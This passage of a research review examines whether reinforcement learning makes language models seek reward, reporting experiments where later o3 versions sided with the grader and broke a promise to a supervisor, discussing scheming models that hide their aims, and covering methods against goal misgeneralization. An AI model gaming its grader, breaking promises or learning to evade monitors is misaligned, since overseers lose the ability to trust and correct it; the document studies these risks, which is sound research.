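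This gives the local skill time to catch up. If it catches up before reward-seeking becomes common, the reward no longer favours either one. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill improves very quickly.

Adding environments changes the outcome through transfer. Suppose that reasoning about the grader in one environment makes such reasoning more likely in every other environment, with a fraction c of the original effect. With N similar environments, the effective speed of learning this reasoning is then α·(1 + (N − 1)c). If local skills don't transfer, they improve no faster than before.

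A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. The formula for the log-odds implies that 1/p falls at the steady rate α(s − l) while p is small. Suppose that 1/p falls by 10 in one environment before the local skill catches up, and that c is 0.1.

| Starting frequency of reward-seeking | Starting value of 1/p | Frequency after training in one environment | Environments needed for it to take over |
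|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.1% | About 91 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.101% | About 991 |

A motive that starts out ten times as rare needs about eleven times as many environments to win. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relation in its full model. The number of environments at which reward-seeking wins, plotted against its starting frequency, forms a nearly straight line on log-log axes. The relation also appears in simulations where environments differ in starting skill and learning speed, and where lessons transfer more easily between similar environments.

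### How much the toy model supports

These results depend on the assumption that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the alternatives. If local skills transfer better, adding environments can favour them instead. One commenter on the post points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well across tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at it. The post calls this unrealistic, since an AI that reasons about the grader still has to write the program. Allowing for this link would make reward-seeking more likely to win. The commenter who raised the arithmetic example also suggests adding a penalty for each skill. If reward-seeking only works on top of a local skill, an AI might do better to improve the local skill than to incur the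 penalty for both.

*Physics of RL* proposes testing the equations on small language models. Experimenters would first train a model to reason about reward fairly often, then measure how quickly this reasoning increases in one environment and how much it transfers to others. The post advises against measuring these quantities in existing large training runs because it would be too hard to isolate each assumption.

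Experiments already support some parts of this picture. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar rule for GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In each batch, a behaviour's weight changes in proportion to π·Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage over the group. Across 318 training runs, predictions made from the model before reinforcement learning were more accurate when they used both starting frequency and reward advantage than when they used starting frequency alone.

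A trait can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small policy was trained with a reward that depended only on a hidden quality of each action. The actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. This trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany low quality. The change could be tracked with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait varies with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

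A trait cannot change if none of the actions display it, whatever its correlation with quality. The same condition applies to reward-seeking. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that a reward function evaluates only the motives a model explores. Environments that would favour reward-seeking, however many there are, cannot reinforce it in a model that never tries it. But a model that knows a great deal about how companies train language models is likely to try it eventually.

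### A prediction about varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents a more general framework called trait selection decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to measure and compare explanations they had mostly argued about in words. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training procedures.

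It predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model suggests this happens because spreading a fixed amount of training over more environments reduces practice at each local skill, while practice at a shared strategy continues to accumulate.

The prediction applies to other general strategies as well as reward-seeking. Trying to do what users and developers intend is also a strategy that works across tasks. The toy model can't represent competition between the two, because it treats every attempt without reward-seeking as using local skills. If the intended motive transfers just as well, greater variety favors both motives over narrow habits, and which of the two training favors depends on how common each was at the start and which earns more reward when the grader is wrong.

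### Creating a disagreement between grader and developer

Højmark and colleagues wanted to find out which of these motives a trained model had. Ordinary tasks couldn't show this, because a model that follows its developers' intention and a model that follows the grader give the same answer whenever the grader and the developers agree. They therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and the developers.

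They used versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on opposite sets of synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. About 4,600 documents covered each party's preference, so each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens.

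Most tests used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The experimenters put the information in documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve an odd preference stated in a prompt, or recognise it as a test.

The measure compares the two copies. Let R(G₁, D₂) be the rate at which a copy uses style 1 when it has learned that the grader prefers style 1 and the developers prefer style 2. The difference

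R(G₁, D₂) − R(G₂, D₁)

is positive if the model tends to side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues convert both rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to change.

Both sets of documents had to contain a disagreement, because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks and begins to use them may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. A similar inference occurred in early experiments with models trained to please a known party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Giving the two parties opposite preferences let the experimenters rule out this explanation.

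Researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

The tendency to side with the grader rose between early and late versions of o3 when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied across evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the model's preference between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly increased the model's sensitivity to the grader rather than to documents in general.

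A further test involved honesty. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in percentage points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

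In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty had the larger effect. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty and promises. This makes each rate harder to interpret on its own, but it affects the comparison between them less.

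Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests in training run by others. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training that rewards one kind of cheating can therefore make a model more responsive to other things it believes the grader wants.

This is the best direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, because the experimenters changed the belief and observed the effect on behaviour. But the measurements cover only coding tasks, and the tested versions of o3 had received no safety training. The run also doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Testing that prediction would require comparing training runs with different varieties of tasks but the same starting model and amount of training.

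In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The toy model is compatible with the results for both Olmo and o3, since reward-seeking may not spread if it starts out too rare or transfers too poorly, but nobody has shown that either condition explains the difference between them.

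### Other motives that fit the same record

Even a model that follows the grader in such a test may not be pursuing reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of motives that lead to the behaviour training selects. One model might pursue reward over a whole attempt, or episode. Another might pursue only the return that follows its current action. A third might pursue influence by trying to remain the version its developers deploy, even if that means getting less reward.

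The first two motives can be impossible to tell apart in training. Language models commonly receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has a return equal to the episode's reward. The two motives lead to different behaviour only if rewards arrive at several points or if some technical detail of training treats actions differently.

A scheming model, which seeks reward only to protect some longer-term aim, could also produce the same training record. Redwood Research considers one argument that such a model is less likely. It has to keep working out that obtaining reward serves its aim, and this reasoning may fade if training never requires it. But that argument concerns inductive bias, and the rewards themselves don't distinguish between the two motives.

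The o3 results leave this question open. The researcher who discusses the motives behind the toy environment's results concludes that nobody can tell what kind of reward-seeker the late version was. A commenter objected that a schemer would have avoided such an obvious hack because it could expose the model's aims. The researcher replied that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the hack was intended, and that developers rarely retrain a model extensively for this degree of misbehaviour. A schemer might therefore see little risk in taking the reward.

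An *honest test* could provide better evidence. In the version Redwood Research describes, developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training process inside an isolated system. A model that pursues only its current reward would set that reward to the maximum. A model that aims to stay in deployment has a reason to refuse, because its developers might not deploy a model that misbehaved. The test can distinguish these motives only if the model believes the offer.

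### Finding and correcting the grader's mistakes

Developers can also look for cases where the grader was wrong. They might use a more careful check only on the finished model, never in training. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a careful reviewer would reject the 20 solutions that used a trick. This would show that the model had learned something other than the intended goal, but not which motive led it to use the trick.

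Correcting the 20 faulty tests raises the intention-following model's score from 980 to 1,000. If the grader-pleasing model keeps targeting the old tests, its score falls to 980. But once it learns what the new tests reward, it also scores 1,000, and the two are tied again. Corrections can remove a false reward and penalize a model that misjudges its grader, but they don't penalize one that predicts the corrected grader accurately.

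Repeated corrections may still help because they remove the advantage that pleasing the grader had over the intended goal. In the toy model, that advantage allows a rare motive to spread. A designer who corrects errors early, before the model learns to exploit them, may therefore prevent a habit that would be harder to remove later.

Penalizing a model for detected cheating may teach it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, instead propose confining what the model learns from detected cases to a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitors couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended tasks.

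Redwood Research warns of a similar problem with tests for bad motives. If developers train a model against honest tests, it may learn not to believe them. Training against visible reward-seeking may also leave a model that seeks influence, which is harder to notice. Developers need to keep some checks out of training to tell whether a correction changed the motive or only taught the model what the new grader rewards.

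### What greater variety can change

Varied tasks are effective against narrow cues. A model that learned to repeat a phrase one grader liked will lose points under other graders, and a model that learned to edit test files gains nothing from that habit when the task is an essay. But the cue "do what the current grader rewards" adjusts to each new grader. In the linear theory's terms, its strength never varies, so comparing environments gives no information about it.

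Varying the graders can help in a more limited way. If a careful human reviewer sometimes replaces an automated test, and the model can't predict when, tricks that satisfy only the test can score worse on average than honest work. Suppose a trick scores 1 point under the test and 0 under the reviewer, while honest work scores 0.8 under either. The trick scores higher on average only if the reviewer grades fewer than 20% of attempts. Above that share, even a reward-seeking model does better by working honestly. Its behaviour improves, but its motive need not change, and the improvement may disappear where the model knows that no careful reviewer will check.

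Models already seem to make such distinctions. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that current models often follow automated graders to the letter but try harder to infer what people want when a person is judging. This would keep some grader-pleasing out of ordinary work, but it might depend on the model's ability to recognise an automated grader. Puria describes, but does not predict, a scenario in which developers remove a model's general knowledge of grading to discourage reward-seeking. In that scenario, the model follows people's instructions to the letter too, because it no longer connects the habit with automated graders.

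## Extra information that tells the goal from the cue

Training rewards cannot distinguish a goal from a perfectly correlated cue. *Auxiliary information* is anything else that bears on the choice between them, such as the date on a photograph, a batch of new levels without rewards, or a person's answer to a question. Task descriptions and written principles also count, although they work largely by changing what is easy for the learner to learn. Much of the research concerns classifiers, where training labels take the place of rewards.

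### Side variables that divide pooled data

Invariance methods need to know which environment each example came from, but many datasets don't record this. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the environments from the inputs and labels alone. One method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), first trains an ordinary model and then uses it to divide the examples into groups.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that pooled data alone cannot, in general, identify the stable feature. It describes two processes that could produce the coloured digits. In the first, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. An invariance method should keep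 shape in the first case and colour in the second, but if the environments are equally large, pooling them gives the same data in both cases.

| Features that match the label | Share of the pooled examples under either process |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label in 75% of the examples and colour in 85%, so both match it in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% under either process. A learner that sees only the pooled examples will therefore learn the same thing in both cases and be wrong in at least one. Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this to any such mixture of environments: another process produces the same joint distribution of inputs and labels but has different stable features, including at least one that was unstable under the original process.

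EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the stable feature, but 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, given the true environments, reached 66.4% for shape and 84.7% for colour.

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses a side variable Z that accompanies each example, such as a time, a place or an annotation. A function ρ assigns the examples to K groups on the basis of Z alone. The objective is

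min over Φ and w, max over ρ and w₁, …, w_K, of R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ) ].

Here Φ extracts features, w is a classifier all groups share, and wₖ is a separate classifier for group k. R is the average loss over all the data, and Rₖ is group k's contribution to it. If wₖ has a lower loss than w in group k, the best classifier for these features differs between groups, and the penalty is positive. The maximization is over divisions of the data into groups, to make this penalty as large as possible, while the minimization is over features, to keep it small.

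In the simplified version of the coloured digits, the best multiplier for colour is 0.6 in one environment, 0.8 in the other and 0.7 in the pooled data. If the date of each image reveals its environment, fitting a separate predictor to each date group lowers the average loss of the colour rule by 0.005 in each group. It doesn't help the shape rule, whose best multiplier is 0.5 in both. The shape rule therefore has the lower penalised loss once the penalty weight λ exceeds 24. If the date is unrelated to the environment, the best multiplier for colour is 0.7 in every group, so the penalty is zero.

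Lin and colleagues also tested ZIN on photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise smiling, which the training data linked to gender. They withheld the gender annotations and supplied others, such as whether the person wore glasses or had blond hair. With one annotation, the worst-case test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for pooled training. With seven, it rose to 67.3%. Invariant risk minimization with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. The useful annotations presumably varied with gender, so a designer can sometimes expose a cue without recording it directly.

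### Why no division exposes a perfectly correlated cue

ZIN makes two demands on the side variable. Let H(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve when it predicts the label Y from X. First, the best use of the goal feature X_G must stay the same however ρ divides the data:

H(Y | X_G, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_G).

This rules out dividing the examples by their labels, for instance. Every example in a group would then have the same label, so a separate classifier could predict it perfectly without using any feature. Second, for every cue feature X_C, at least one division must make its best use differ between groups:

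H(Y | X_C) − H(Y | X_C, ρ(Z)) > 0.

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the stable features if both conditions hold and λ is suitable, and fails if either condition does not hold.

A perfectly correlated cue cannot meet the second condition if the goal meets the first. The two features are interchangeable for a predictor in each group, just as they are in the whole dataset, so

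H(Y | X_C) − H(Y | X_C, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_G) − H(Y | X_G, ρ(Z)) = 0.

If a designer sorted CoinRun's original training levels by background, difficulty or date, the end wall would still predict the reward as well as the coin does in every group. Side variables like these are useful when the link between cue and label already varies within the data but nobody has recorded where it varies.

### New inputs without labels

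Situations where the goal and the cue differ are often easier to collect than to label. The *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis) method (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses unlabelled examples to find candidate rules, then a few labels to choose between them.

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, but a new, unlabelled collection also includes cows on sand and camels on grass. DivDis trains one network with several heads, which are final layers that each make their own prediction. Every head must classify the training photographs correctly. On the new photographs, DivDis pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence, so one head may learn to classify the animal and another the landscape.

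The objective has three terms:

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is head i's loss on the training data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the new data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. D(fᵢ) compares head i's mix of answers on the new data with an expected mix, to keep the head from giving every new photograph the same answer.

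If all four combinations of animal and landscape are equally common in the new photographs, a head that classifies the animal and a head that classifies the landscape agree on half of them. Knowing one head's answer then doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both classify the landscape always agree, so their mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two equally common answers. It is also one bit if the second head reverses the first head's answer to every new photograph, because the second head still relies on the landscape. Maximizing disagreement alone would favor this reversal.

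To choose a head, the program finds the new examples on which the heads differ most and asks a person to label some of them. If there are two possible answers and the heads differ, exactly one head is right, so one label can be enough when both heads are accurate. Labelling random examples is less efficient because the heads may agree on all of them. If the heads differ on half of the examples, this happens with four random labels 1 time in 16. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at which part of a training image each head responds to.

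### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues altered three standard datasets so that a cue predicted every training label. One of them, Waterbirds, contains images of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. They removed every training image of a water bird on land or a land bird on water, but kept such images in the unlabelled data.

DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, while an ordinary ensemble of models reached 34.8% on its own worst combination. Using labels to select the best member of the ordinary ensemble raised this only to 36.0%, because none of the members had learned to classify the bird well.

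On Waterbirds and a dataset of faces, Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that learn directly from labelled examples of the new kind. One adds them to the training set, and the other retrains only the network's last layer. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either method did with 128. It also had the advantage of using the unlabelled images, but these usually cost much less than labels.

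### How often the new inputs must separate goal and cue

DivDis works only if the goal and the cue differ in some of the new data, and works best if they differ in about half. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains a second predictor to contradict the first on every new input. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck.

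They then varied the share of unlabelled images that broke this pairing. D-BAT did best when the share was 100%, and DivDis when it was 50%. Away from these values, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. As the share approached zero, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance.

DivDis has this problem because it penalizes mutual information between its heads. If the two possible answers are equally common, and the goal and the cue give different answers on only 10% of the new inputs, the correct pair of heads has a mutual information of about 0.53 bits, so the objective penalizes the pair the designer wants. If the goal and the cue never differ, the penalty is one bit, and training can lower it only by making the heads disagree about something irrelevant.

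The learner's biases still matter. In standard tests, Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points when they used the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best. The best combination depended on the unlabelled data. Using more than two predictors brought no meaningful improvement.

*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) had earlier used such biases deliberately. It trained one model on the outlines of objects and another limited to small patches of each image, so the first had to rely on shape and the second mainly on texture. Each model then labelled new images for the other. When the false correlation did not hold in those images, this joint training could steer the models away from it.

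*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with the rate of disagreement. ACE stands for "algorithm for concept extrapolation". The designer sets a minimum share of the new inputs on which the goal and the cue should differ. At each step, the program finds the inputs on which the heads are already most likely to disagree and trains the heads to disagree more confidently there, leaving them free to agree on the rest.

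For example, with 1,000 new images and a minimum disagreement rate of 10%, the program selects the 50 images that the first head is most likely to label 0 and the second 1, and the 50 most likely to get the opposite labels. If the goal and the cue differ on 300 images, 150 in each direction, the correct pair of heads can fully meet this requirement. If they differ on only 20, the program pushes the heads to disagree on at least 80 images where the goal and the cue agree.

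Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets with perfect correlation in training. With the minimum set to 10%, it outperformed earlier methods when the true share was 10%. With the minimum at 50%, it outperformed them when the true share was at least 50% but did poorly when it was lower. The loss on held-out data gives some indication of the right minimum, although they admit that their rule for interpreting it is somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads can fit the training data and still learn to disagree about an unrelated feature.

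One application of ACE resembles the problem of a grader that a model can fool. A classifier trains on cases in which several measurements accurately report an outcome, then must tell real successes from failures that an agent has disguised by tampering with the measurements. Tampering only makes failures look like successes, so when the heads disagree, the intended head is the one that outputs "failure", and choosing it requires no labels. On one benchmark, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method at ranking real successes above false ones. On a second, it beat the standard baselines but not the best method.

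### One human choice in CoinRun

The company Aligned AI had applied an earlier version of ACE to the coin problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places. While exploring, the agent received no rewards, moved mostly to the right and stored the images from its first 50 steps.

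From these images and the original rewards, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could compare an image that scored highly under the first function with one that scored highly under the second, and choose the coin function. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function in place of the game's reward.

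| Agent | Coins collected in 50,000 test levels |
|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves and jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.7% |

The first row is a baseline for how many coins an agent can hit by accident, and it leaves 44.5% of the coins uncollected. The standard agent's lead over this baseline equals 8% of those uncollected coins, and the two ACE agents' leads equal 22% and 36%. ACE therefore changed what the agent pursued, but even the better ACE agent missed more than a quarter of all the coins. Some of those misses may be due to difficult obstacles rather than a wrong goal.

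The agent received no new reward information from the game, as the paper states, but the best result also depended on one bit of information from a person, who chose between two images. The agent that averaged both functions did not get this information. Collecting the coin ends a level, so to score fully on both functions, that agent had to visit the end first and then come back for the coin. This may explain part of its lower result.

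Armstrong and colleagues call the algorithm proprietary and do not describe how it produced the two candidates, so other researchers cannot reproduce the experiment from the paper. The 2025 paper publishes a loss function, but its experiments are on image and text classifiers, so they support the general approach without confirming the CoinRun result.

### Asking an expert in unfamiliar levels

An agent can also wait until deployment and ask for help when something looks wrong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent trained with the coin at the end of every level, and a second, which served as the expert, trained with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could let the expert choose its next action. Trinh and colleagues measured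 how the rewards changed with the share of steps on which the expert chose.

Five of the rules for asking relied on the agent's uncertainty. Under one of them, the agent asked for help whenever its preferred action had an unusually low probability compared with its training levels. All five rules worked better than no help. But the agent mostly asked after it had already made its mistake and reached the end wall, where the coin had been in training. It seldom asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the expert's advice came early enough to matter.

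Trinh and colleagues next tried a program that detects unusual observations. It barely improved on the uncertainty rules when given the raw screen image, and did about as well as asking at random when given the agent's internal features.

To see how much room for improvement remained, they trained two controllers on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. Both greatly outperformed the other rules. The controller that saw the screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps with a visible coin and never when no coin was visible. The one that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with a visible coin and 13.4% without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

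These results suggest the agent's internal features did not represent the coin at all, which agrees with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no discernible difference to their critic's estimates. An agent gains little from representing the goal separately when the goal is perfectly correlated with the cue, and a rule based on the agent's own uncertainty can't respond to an object the agent doesn't represent.

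The agent also keeps needing this kind of help. If it asks on 10% of steps, it needs about 10,000 expert moves to play 1,000 levels of 100 steps each. It needs about 10,000 more for the next 1,000 levels, because the agent in this experiment did not learn from the expert's actions.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model can replace the human adviser and also look for the ambiguity before deployment. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using GPT-4 Turbo, which is now well behind newer models. They trained a mouse in the cheese maze for two thirds of the planned 75 million steps, with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. They then gave GPT-4 text descriptions of the mouse's mazes and paths, told it that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese, and asked how the mouse's behaviour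 might fail elsewhere.

In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. It also raised other possible problems. One printed answer lists eight, including the location of the cheese, larger mazes, moving walls and false cheeses. Nait El Barj and Sautory, who already knew which problem they were studying, pursued only the location of the cheese.

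They moved the cheese to random places, recorded 158 of the mouse's attempts and formed 1,800 pairs of them. GPT-4 chose the better attempt in each pair. The experimenters presented every pair in both orders, because GPT-4 favoured whichever attempt came second. From these choices they trained a reward model, which scores each move so that the preferred attempt tends to have the higher total. If two attempts have totals A and B, the model's predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

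exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

The mouse then finished training with this learned reward, but in mazes like the original ones. Nait El Barj and Sautory imposed this restriction to represent a designer who cannot change the training environment.

The method improved test performance when the cheese's position had varied during training within regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, with the largest improvement at size 4. It did not help when the cheese had always been in the same place. The general proof about perfect correlation explains this failure, because the learned reward, like the original one, depends only on what happens in the maze. GPT-4's judgements contained information about the right goal, but in this case the mouse never trained in a maze where that information made a difference.

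Nait El Barj and Sautory could have used the learned reward in the mazes with displaced cheese. Training would then have included rewarded levels that distinguish the goal from the cue, much like those Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, except that GPT-4 would have supplied the reward. The ACE agent in CoinRun trained this way, seeing the displaced coins as it learned.

GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes itself, all of them very short, but it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese 77% of the time. An adviser can therefore be useful for a task it cannot perform, provided it knows the goal and can recognise success.

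### Marking features as irrelevant

The methods so far gather information about new situations. A person can instead examine the trained network and remove the cue from it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique for doing this, called SHIFT, and tested it on a perfectly correlated cue. The classifier in the test used the internal activity of a small language model to predict whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. The cue was gender, which predicted profession perfectly in the training biographies.

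SHIFT begins with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the language model's internal activity x into features that people can often interpret:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a feature's fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature for the current text, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at a time. ε(x) is the part the autoencoder does not capture, which accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance.

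The next step is to find the features that influence the classifier. If m is the classifier's output, the effect of removing feature i is

m(x | do(fᵢ = 0)) − m(x).

Calculating this separately for every feature would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from the slope of m. If a feature has a strength of 2 and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of strength, removing the feature should lower m by about 0.6. A person then judges which influential features are irrelevant to the task and sets those to zero. The classifier can also be retrained on the remaining features with the same biased data.

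| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These figures come from a balanced test set, in which gender does not predict profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. With the marked features and retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, without any new labels.

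Retraining helps because the original classifier had learned too little about profession. In the earlier calculation with a coin and a wall, removing the wall's signal leaves an output of 0.1 for the coin. If training then resumes without that signal, only the coin can reduce the error, and its weight rises to 1.

With SHIFT, nobody needs to know the cue in advance, but someone has to recognise it among the features. Marks and colleagues also tried selecting features automatically, using balanced data to find those most responsible for predicting gender. This matched human selection in overall accuracy, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for human selection.

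Later studies have often used this test to compare ways of finding features. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), autoencoders specialised for rare concepts improved profession accuracy by 1.7%, again with features selected automatically. The automated version in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) chooses features with a probe trained to predict gender, so it needs labels for the cue and works only if somebody has already identified that cue. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to rank features but goes back to identifying the gender-related ones by hand.

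The method also assumes that the network represents the goal separately from the cue. Before a language model trains on the biased biographies, it has already trained on many descriptions of professors and nurses of both genders. The CoinRun agent had no comparable earlier training, and its internal features apparently did not include the coin. Removing such an agent's representation of the end wall would take away its cue, and it would have no representation of the goal to use instead until further training created one.

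### Costs and points of failure

| Information supplied | Main cost | Who or what must find the ambiguity | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side variables | A record for each example | The search over divisions of the data | Goal and cue coincide in every example |
| Unlabelled situations and a few labels | Access to new situations | The disagreement between heads | The new situations seldom or never separate goal and cue |
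| Expert help | The expert's time throughout deployment | The agent's rule for asking | The agent does not represent the goal |
| Language-model judgements | New levels and many comparisons | The language model or the designer | The agent trains only where goal and cue coincide |
| Marked features | Human inspection of the network | The person who inspects the features | The cue is unrecognisable or mixed with the goal |

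Choosing between two ready-made candidates takes far less human effort than the other options. One answer was enough in CoinRun, while an expert has to remain available for as long as the agent is in use. But it works only if the candidates include the intended goal. If a patch of light accompanies the coin everywhere, as in the earlier example of a flawed simulator, the algorithm may offer "reach the end" and "reach the light", and illustrate the second with an image that shows both the light and the coin. A person who wants the agent to get coins will choose that image, and the agent will learn to seek the light, because a single choice between two candidates cannot distinguish three possible goals.

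The new situations therefore have to separate the goal from every cue the agent might adopt, including cues nobody has thought of. Collecting them where the agent will work is a good start, because they will tend to include the disagreements between goal and cue that matter there. This protects less well against rare situations or changes after the data was collected. Marked features avoid the need for new situations but have a similar gap, since a person can remove only the cues that the autoencoder finds.

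All of these experiments also used an adviser who knew the goal or could recognise it. The expert in CoinRun had trained with the true reward on displaced coins, GPT-4 received a prompt stating that the mouse should reach the cheese, and anyone can tell a water bird from a land bird. Harder tasks may not have such an adviser. Marks and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on human feedback, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may predict the reward equally well. If an overseer approves of a convincing but wrong answer, that overseer's labels will favour the cue, and collecting more of them would reinforce the mistake.

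Information that doesn't depend on judging the difficult answer is more valuable in such a case. The measurement-tampering experiment relied on knowing which way an agent would cheat, and SHIFT relied on recognising a concept inside the network. A person who cannot tell whether a complicated proof is correct may still recognise a feature that responds to what the reader wants to hear. Finding such a feature in a large model, and removing it without damaging the model's understanding of people, is a much harder problem than the one about professors and nurses, and researchers may not be able to solve it.
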